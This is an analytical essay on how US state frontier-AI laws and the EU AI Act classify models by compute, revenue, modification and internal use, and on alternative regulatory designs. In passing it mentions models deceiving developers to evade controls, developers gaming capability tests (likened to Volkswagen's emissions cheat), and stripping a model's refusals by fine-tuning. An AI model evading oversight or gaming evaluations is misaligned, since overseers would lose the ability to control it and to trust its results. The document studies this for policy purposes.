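### Rich investors, little revenue

The state laws use revenue to exempt smaller companies from some requirements. A developer counts as "large" only if it and its affiliates had combined revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Suppose a new laboratory raises $5 billion from investors, trains model C and has no customers yet. It is a frontier developer but not a large one. When it releases the model, it must publish the release date, intended uses and a few other facts, and it must report critical incidents. It doesn't have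 to have a safety framework or assess catastrophic risks.

California added this distinction during the bill's passage, according to a State Assembly committee analysis. New York's original act instead covered developers that had spent over $100 million on computing to train frontier models, which would have included the new laboratory. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the switch to revenue as narrowing the law. But the amendment also widened the law by removing from the definition of a frontier model the requirement that its computing cost exceed $100 million. Under that requirement, models would have dropped out as computing got cheaper.

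A company's revenue shows whether it can afford compliance staff, but has little to do with how dangerous its models are. Spending on training is more closely related to the risk, and it also shows that a company has money.

New York also exempts accredited universities in the state when they do academic research on AI models. Its law defines a "person" to include only nongovernmental organizations, so it would not cover a model that a government agency trains for itself.

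### Harms that are too small or too scattered

Even for a covered model, the state laws deal with only a few dangers. A "catastrophic risk" must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

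If criminals use a model for 2,000 separate frauds of $1 million each, the total damage is $2 billion, but no single incident comes close to the limit. A model that gives thousands of patients bad advice also falls outside the definition, because bad advice is not one of the listed kinds of conduct. Other laws may apply to both cases. The definition also excludes lawful federal government activity, which could matter for military uses.

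The EU's definition of systemic risk is broader. It includes foreseeable harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole, if the harm comes from the capabilities of the most advanced models and can spread widely.

### When is an update a new model?

In the three states, a developer must publish a new report by the day it releases a "substantially modified" frontier model. The laws don't define this phrase. A large developer must explain in its framework how it decides that a modification is substantial, so the company sets its own threshold for review. The law holds the company to its framework, but the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex showed that people can interpret the wording in different ways.

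The Commission avoids the question by treating a model and its later versions as one model from the start of the main training run. A provider must keep assessing that model, whatever name it gives an update. But the EU's code of practice, which companies can voluntarily follow to show that they comply with the Act, allows a shortcut in deciding how much testing each version needs.

A company that signs the code normally needs independent outside experts to evaluate a systemic-risk model, in addition to its own tests. It can do without them for a particular risk if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference must already have gone through the code's full assessment, or have been on the market when the code came out, and the company must know it well and have no good reason to consider its risks unacceptable. The company then has to establish that:

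- it foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause the harm
- the new model scores no higher on quick, up-to-date benchmarks for that risk, apart from negligible differences
- it knows of no change in design, abilities or safeguards that would materially increase the risk

This is a sensible way to save scarce experts for models that are actually new. It is riskier for dangers that depend on how a model behaves, such as the harmful answers GPT-4.1 gave after fine-tuning, which quick benchmarks of ability would not have revealed. The company also makes the comparison itself, and if it gets it wrong, the outsiders who might have noticed the mistake won't review the model.

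### When someone else changes the model

Suppose the developer of model C publishes its weights, and another company uses 10²⁴ operations to retrain it to stop refusing questions about hacking. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that, under the EU guidelines, a company that modifies somebody else's model becomes a provider only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. For model C, a third is 8 × 10²⁵ operations, or 80 times what the company used.

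The company isn't a frontier developer in the American states either, because it hasn't used 10²⁶ operations itself. The developer of model C must assess its own model, and a careful developer would consider that people might remove the safeguards. But these rules don't require anyone to test the version that answers the questions.

The EU's high compute threshold protects the thousands of businesses that adapt models for harmless purposes, such as writing in a company's house style. A company that exceeds it while modifying a systemic-risk model takes on all the systemic-risk duties, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. But compute is a poor guide to which changes are dangerous, because teaching a model a new language may take far more of it than removing a safeguard.

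### The model and the product built on it

The AI Act has separate rules for models and for systems, which are products built with a model. If a business uses another company's model to build software that ranks job applicants, the business has the duties for a high-risk system, and the model's developer keeps the duties for the model. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* describes this as the normal division of duties.

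The division is reasonable because the developer knows how it trained the model but can't test it for every job its customers might give it, while the business using it knows the job but can't see the training data. Problems arise where one side needs information that the other doesn't have to provide.

Suppose the business instead uses model A, which its developer has released under a free and open-source licence. Since model A is also below the systemic-risk threshold, the developer is normally exempt from preparing documentation for businesses that build on it. The business must still document and test its ranking software. It can measure how the software treats different groups of applicants, but it may never learn why the software treats them that way, or what the developer changed in the next version of the model.

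A developer can also pass its duties to another business. If the developer clearly excludes its model from the EU market and a business puts the model into a product there anyway, that business becomes responsible for the model as well as the product. A firm with ten employees could then have to explain to the European Commission how the model was trained, even though it had no part in the training.

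The state laws set no separate duties for the product. Companies that only use, host or build applications on other developers' models are not frontier developers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). If a start-up gives model C tools that make it much better at breaking into networks, the start-up has no duties under these laws. Model C's developer has to manage the risk, though it may not know the tools exist.

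### Models that stay inside the company

A company can also use a model without releasing it. Mills (2026) reports in the Axios news article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates told Axios that many employees no longer believe these models can be released safely. Staff are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and some think training should stop.

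The sources are anonymous, and their fears don't show how dangerous the models are. But neither company dismissed the problem. OpenAI's spokesperson pointed to new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that the company's responsibility starts in training and includes its own use of models.

Release is a reasonable main trigger because millions of strangers can misuse a public model, while a company knows its own staff and can switch off an internal one. Researchers also need to try out unfinished models without writing a public report on each. But keeping a model internal protects outsiders only if it can't get out, as the Hugging Face break-in showed.

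In all three states, "deploy" means making a model available to a third party. A company that keeps model C to itself therefore never has to publish the report required when a model is deployed, including the summary of its risk assessments and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. Giving third parties access mainly to evaluate the model doesn't count as deploying it.

Publishing a model's work probably doesn't count as releasing it either. According to Mills, an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Anyone can read the proof, but doing so doesn't give them access to the model. Some people expect companies to keep their strongest models internal and offer outsiders products based on them. A customer who types questions into such a product is surely using the model, but one who buys a finished drug design may not be.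 The model behind that design could then affect the public for years without a release report.

### What developers still owe for internal use

New York nearly treated internal use as deployment. Its original act defined "deploy" to include using a frontier model, except for purposes such as training, developing or evaluating it. A large developer would have had to publish a safety protocol and implement appropriate safeguards before using the model for its own accounting, for example. The act also prohibited deployment that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amendment removed both the prohibition and the broader definition.

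In California, a large developer must still explain in its framework how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The framework must also cover how the company secures unreleased weights and reviews its safeguards before using a model "extensively" internally. The law doesn't define "extensively" or set a minimum test.

The developer must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of these internal risks every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer specifies. New York and Illinois have similar rules, except that any different schedule needs officials' agreement. According to Pistillo, GPT-4 was available inside OpenAI for six months before its release in 2023, so two quarterly summaries could have fallen due in that time. But a model that a company uses heavily for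 six weeks before releasing it might be public before officials read about it.

The summaries are confidential. That is partly justified, since a description of how a model escaped its controls could help attackers or competitors. But outsiders can't tell whether a company has sent a thorough assessment or a single page. From 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* will require large developers to hire an independent auditor each year. The auditor can see unredacted documents and will check whether the developer complies with its duties, including those on internal use. The developer must publish the auditor's report with redactions.

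New York and Illinois also forbid large developers from developing or operating a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement, even if they never release the model. In New York, the statement must give the company's owners, addresses and contacts, so the state learns who has such a model but not what the model can do.

Developers must report critical incidents whether or not the model is public, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in the other two states. But the definition of a critical incident is narrow. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face that hurt nobody and caused no catastrophic damage would count mainly if the model had deceived its own developer to get around controls. The deception would also have to show a materially greater catastrophic risk and happen outside a test meant to provoke it. New York's original act would have covered such a case more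 easily, because it included a model acting on its own without a user's request, if that was evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. California also narrowed some of its categories to incidents that cause actual harm, according to the Assembly analysis.

### Does the EU law reach internal use?

The AI Act doesn't mention internal deployment by name, and Pistillo calls it an open question whether the Act covers it. One argument for coverage is that the Act applies to providers that put an AI system "into service", which includes supplying it for their "own use in the Union". Another is that, under the Act's definitions, a provider places a model on the market by supplying it for use in the course of a commercial activity, even free of charge. Pistillo argues that this can include use in the provider's own business, and notes that the Commission's guidelines give a model used for internal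 processes as an example.

The Act's preamble limits that example by excluding models used for purely internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights. A model that sorts a company's old emails might well qualify, but one that writes most of the code for the company's public products would be much less likely to.

However, Article 2 exempts from the Act models and systems that a company develops and puts into service solely for scientific research and development. It also exempts research, testing and development before a model or system reaches the market or enters service. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model likewise excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market.

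Pistillo reconciles these provisions by treating the start of internal use as the dividing line. Testing before that point would be outside the Act. Afterwards the Act could apply, unless the company built the model and uses it only for scientific research. A model that also helps the legal and personnel departments would lose the exception. This reading is plausible, but it gives the strongest claim to the exception to a model that only helps design its successors. Many researchers consider that the most worrying internal use, because people could lose track of how the next models work.

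Where a model is used could decide a case before these other questions matter. If only staff in San Francisco use the model, it is hard to call that use "in the Union". Giving the Dublin office access would make the argument for coverage much stronger.

The Act applies more clearly to a model that a company intends to sell in Europe. The provider's duties then cover the model's whole life, including development before release. Under the code of practice, the company should continue developing the model only if it judges the systemic risks acceptable. A company that decides a model is too dangerous to sell may therefore have a better argument that the Act doesn't cover that model than a company preparing a safer model for release.

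## What rules would depend less on the label?

Companies, armies and government agencies often choose the category that determines whether anyone reviews their AI systems. Six kinds of rule would leave them less choice. Three systems are useful for testing these rules because each can escape much of the review described so far: a tool that ranks job applicants for a recruiter, software that ranks targets for an officer, and a powerful model that a company uses only internally.

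### Define the category by effect

A law can cover any technology that affects a decision, whatever its maker calls it. The California Privacy Protection Agency partly did this in 2025, when it removed the term "artificial intelligence" from its rules on automated decisions. One commenter feared that companies would then claim their algorithms were "actually AI and therefore exempt". The agency replied that the rules apply to any technology, including AI, that processes personal information and replaces human decision-making.

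That closed one loophole, but companies can still argue about the word "replaces". Supporters of stronger rules say an employer can now avoid the rules by claiming that its tool only advises people, according to LAist's *California regulator weakens AI rules*. A definition based on function helps only if companies can't easily misdescribe the function.

A test that counts any influence has the opposite problem. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) criticises HB 1709, a bill that Texas legislators considered until March 2025. The bill would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI decisions that could have a "material impact" on access to jobs, loans and other services, and it counted small choices leading up to those outcomes as decisions. An employer might have needed both documents just to advertise a job on social media, because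 an algorithm picks who sees the advertisement. A court might have rejected that reading, but employers would have had to count on that.

California's estimates give some idea of the cost of a broader definition. The California Privacy Protection Agency (2024) expected its broader draft to cost businesses $835 million in the first year for the automated-decision rules alone, and $125 million to $250 million in each later year. After the agency narrowed the definition, its staff cut the first-year estimate to $143 million. The agency now expects 5,233 businesses to have to comply, about a tenth of the original number.

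CalChamber (2025), a business lobby, complained that the agency had drastically underestimated the costs of the draft. The estimates also leave out what applicants might gain from catching a tool that wrongly rejects people. The agency valued the benefits of its whole package of privacy rules at $282 billion over ten years, but it counted only the cybercrime losses that businesses would avoid.

The CSIS proposal to define autonomous weapons by what an agent can do would make the review of military software depend less on its label. Congress has taken a smaller step in Section 1533 of the 2026 defence act, which tells a Pentagon team to set levels of assessment by a model's "ultimate use case-based risk". Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, point out that the act doesn't define this phrase. The team's framework isn't due until June 2027, and the Pentagon has until January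 2028 to assess its major systems.

### Presume coverage and publish the exemption

Lawmakers could instead presume that a rule applies to every system of a certain kind, and require anyone who says it doesn't apply to publish their reasons. The EU's register of exempt systems does part of this, although it no longer includes a summary of the reasons. American agencies must also give written reasons when they override OMB's presumption that a use is high-impact. Some of these explanations are too short to reveal much, but without the public inventory, outsiders would not have known which overrides to question.

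When the Pentagon waives senior review of an autonomous weapon, it must send Congress an unclassified notice within 30 days, according to Basumallik and colleagues. The notice must describe the weapon, give the reasons for the waiver and state its duration, though the Pentagon can put secret details in an annex. Congress also requires yearly reports until the end of 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons that the department approves and deploys. Software that ranks targets needs no waiver if the Pentagon considers it outside the directive, so Congress gets no notice about it. Lawmakers could require the same kind of notice whenever the Pentagon decides that targeting software is not part of a weapon.

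Requiring businesses to explain in writing why a rule doesn't apply to them would be fairly cheap. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Economic and Fiscal Impact Statement* counts 52,326 businesses that its privacy rules affect, and about 47,000 of them fall outside the rules on automated decisions. If each of those 47,000 spent five hours on an explanation, at $100 an hour, the total cost would be about $24 million. Four full-time officials could read all the explanations in about a year, at ten minutes each.

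The strongest objection is that a company can write a plausible paragraph about almost anything. In ten minutes, a reviewer can notice that an explanation is missing but not that it is false. The written record is still useful later, because an employer that told the regulator its recruiters read every application will find it hard to claim otherwise in court.

### Measure what a model can do

Under a capability trigger, a model needs review if it passes a test, such as completing a simulated cyberattack. This would catch some models that compute thresholds miss. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from September 2024 that beat many larger ones at mathematics and coding. Its training almost certainly used fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

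Companies have tried capability triggers in their own safety frameworks, but borderline results have been a problem. OpenAI's two Codex models were a few attempts apart on one hacking benchmark, yet only the newer one received the stricter rating. Scores also depend on test conditions, so a developer could get a result below the threshold by giving the model less reasoning time.

Regulators in older industries have faced this kind of gaming. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency found that some Volkswagen diesel cars could detect official emissions tests and ran their full pollution controls only during them. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

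Ball and Ramakrishnan mainly object that developers have a reason not to look for dangerous capabilities if finding one brings legal duties. Failing to look would be especially harmful now, because the public relies on developers for much of what it knows about these risks. Karnofsky describes pressure inside Anthropic to declare that its systems lacked dangerous capabilities, which suggests that the worry is realistic.

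A law could weaken this incentive by making every large developer run the same tests, with at least a set amount of time and tools, whatever result it expects. But another rule would then have to define a large developer. Thorough testing is also expensive. OpenAI's attacks on its own safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex took nearly two years' worth of one person's working hours.

### Regulate the company

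In a paper, Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating the company instead of the model. Their sample wording would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on developing general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one, though they offer the figure as an illustration. Ball co-wrote the paper before joining the White House science office.

This rule would cover the new laboratory described in the previous section if it planned to spend enough, even though its lack of revenue exempts it from the state laws' main duties. The rule would also cover a small model that a large developer distilled from a bigger one. The company would report at regular intervals on all its models, including internal ones, so nobody would have to decide whether an update was a new model. It would also report major decisions between those dates.

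Regulators can approve drugs one at a time because a drug doesn't usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory, but they watch a bank as a whole because its products can become risky overnight if it fails. Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI developers are more like banks, partly because some dangers don't come from any particular model. For example, a spy might steal a valuable training method, or an employee might sabotage the company's safety controls.

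A company might try to avoid the rule by dividing its spending among several subsidiaries. Courts and regulators already deal with this in banking and labour law by treating companies under common control as one. With only five to ten American firms at the frontier, this would also be easy to notice. It might be harder to spot a company whose accountants label part of its research as ordinary product development, since the sample wording covers only work aimed at broadly capable models.

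The proposal's main weakness is that dangerous abilities may spread to cheaper models from smaller companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge that they "do not have any very good answer" to this. The proposal also leaves out narrow systems such as facial recognition and insurance software, so it would not cover a small vendor's hiring tool or most targeting software.

### Report incidents whatever the label

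A duty to report accidents can apply to many categories at once. The American crash-reporting order covers both driver assistance and automated driving, and it helped investigators find the pattern in Tesla's crashes. Reporting is a small burden for a company with few incidents.

Illinois's rules for reporting AI incidents still depend partly on the label. The state requires developers to report critical incidents involving frontier models but only encourages them to report incidents with other models. The required reports are due within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Members of the public can also report frontier incidents, and the form must include a question about whether the incident involved internal use. From 2029, officials must send the legislature and the governor a yearly report with anonymised totals.

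People can report an incident only after the harm, and only if somebody recognises it. A rejected applicant can't tell whether the software made a mistake, so a hiring tool could reject thousands of good candidates without anyone reporting an incident. For hiring, the law would have to define an incident statistically, for example as an impact ratio below 0.8. A strike on the wrong building is easier to recognise, but investigators may need months to find out whether software contributed to it, as they did after Minab.

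### Let outsiders check the label

The best evidence on outside checks comes from New York City, where the state comptroller's team found 17 possible violations of the hiring law that the city had missed. The team could do this because it chose which companies to examine and did not depend on them for payment.

Illinois will require large frontier developers to hire independent private auditors, and it is the only state to do so, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Cooley (2026) compares the requirement with outside audits of online platforms under the EU's Digital Services Act. The developer pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and payment can't depend on the result, but the auditor may still hope to be rehired the next year.

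The audit covers the developer's safety framework, including its definition of a substantially modified model. An auditor could find that a company had misapplied its own definition, which might have helped in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. But a developer that wrongly considers itself below the compute or revenue threshold won't hire an auditor. Somebody else would have to check, as the comptroller did, companies that claim the law doesn't cover them.

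The audit also checks whether a company follows its framework, but a weak framework is easy to follow. ARI, an advocacy group that wants a federal law, criticizes existing laws in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* for not requiring a developer's safety practices to be adequate. The fines are also modest. A first violation costs at most $1 million, which is 0.2% of the yearly revenue at which a developer counts as large.

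### Three systems under six rules

The table assumes that lawmakers apply each rule to the armed forces as well as to businesses, which current laws mostly don't do. It also assumes that small specialist companies make the hiring and targeting software.

| Rule | Applicant-ranking tool | Target-ranking software | Internal-only model | Harmless systems it might also cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect on a decision | Yes, if advice counts | Yes, if advice counts | Only if it influences a covered decision | Job advertisements, spreadsheets |
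| Presumed coverage | Yes | Yes | Yes | Nearly everything, until its owner files an exemption |
| Measured capability | Probably not | Probably not | Yes, if the company must test it before internal use | A very capable model that only translates manuals |
| Company spending | No | No | Yes | A large developer's minor products |
| Incident reports | Only if the law counts statistical harm | After a wrongful strike | After an incident | Programs with trivial faults |
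| Outside checks | Yes, if the checker can examine exempt tools | Yes, with security clearance | Yes, if the developer is under the law | None beyond those in the underlying rule |

Capability tests work poorly for the first two systems because neither has to be very capable to cause harm. A crude formula can reject good applicants, and an accurate ranking program can rely on a ten-year-old map. The effect test may miss the internal model, because a model that designs its own successor may not be making a decision about anyone.

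Only presumed coverage applies to all three systems beforehand, and it does so because it applies to almost everything else too. An outside check covers whatever the underlying rule lets the checker see.

### The case for narrow categories

Broad rules can make reviewers less effective. Suppose there are 10,000 AI systems, 200 of them dangerous, and a regulator can examine 500 thoroughly. If it picks them at random, it will find about ten of the dangerous ones. If it instead picks them from a narrow category of 1,000 systems that includes 150 of the dangerous ones, it will find about 75. Even if half of those 150 are relabeled to avoid the category, it will still find about 40. A category that some developers evade can therefore be much better than none, but the regulator will miss the dangerous systems outside it unless it reserves some reviews for systems there.

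Small firms also have fewer people to share the work. The California Privacy Protection Agency estimates that its whole package of rules will cost a small business between $6,058 and $38,225 initially, then $16,377 a year. Most of the package's cost comes from cybersecurity audits, and the narrowed automated-decision rules account for 9%. That share would be larger if the rules also covered tools that give advice.

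If thousands of companies have to write risk assessments, many will copy a template. Brandie Nonnecke, a member of the California regulator's board, worried that if industry decides what an assessment should contain, companies could end up "writing the exam by which they're graded" (quoted by LAist). A regulator with fewer companies to supervise has more time to decide what the assessments should contain.

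Clear rules also let companies plan. ARI (2026) wrote in August that the Trump administration was regularly preventing the release of frontier models "based on unspecified criteria". Companies can't easily avoid such a system by relabelling a product, since nobody outside the government knows which label matters. But developers also don't know which tests to run before asking for permission, and the public can't check whether officials treat similar models alike. A published threshold of 10²⁶ operations misclassifies some models, but a developer can work out in advance whether it applies.
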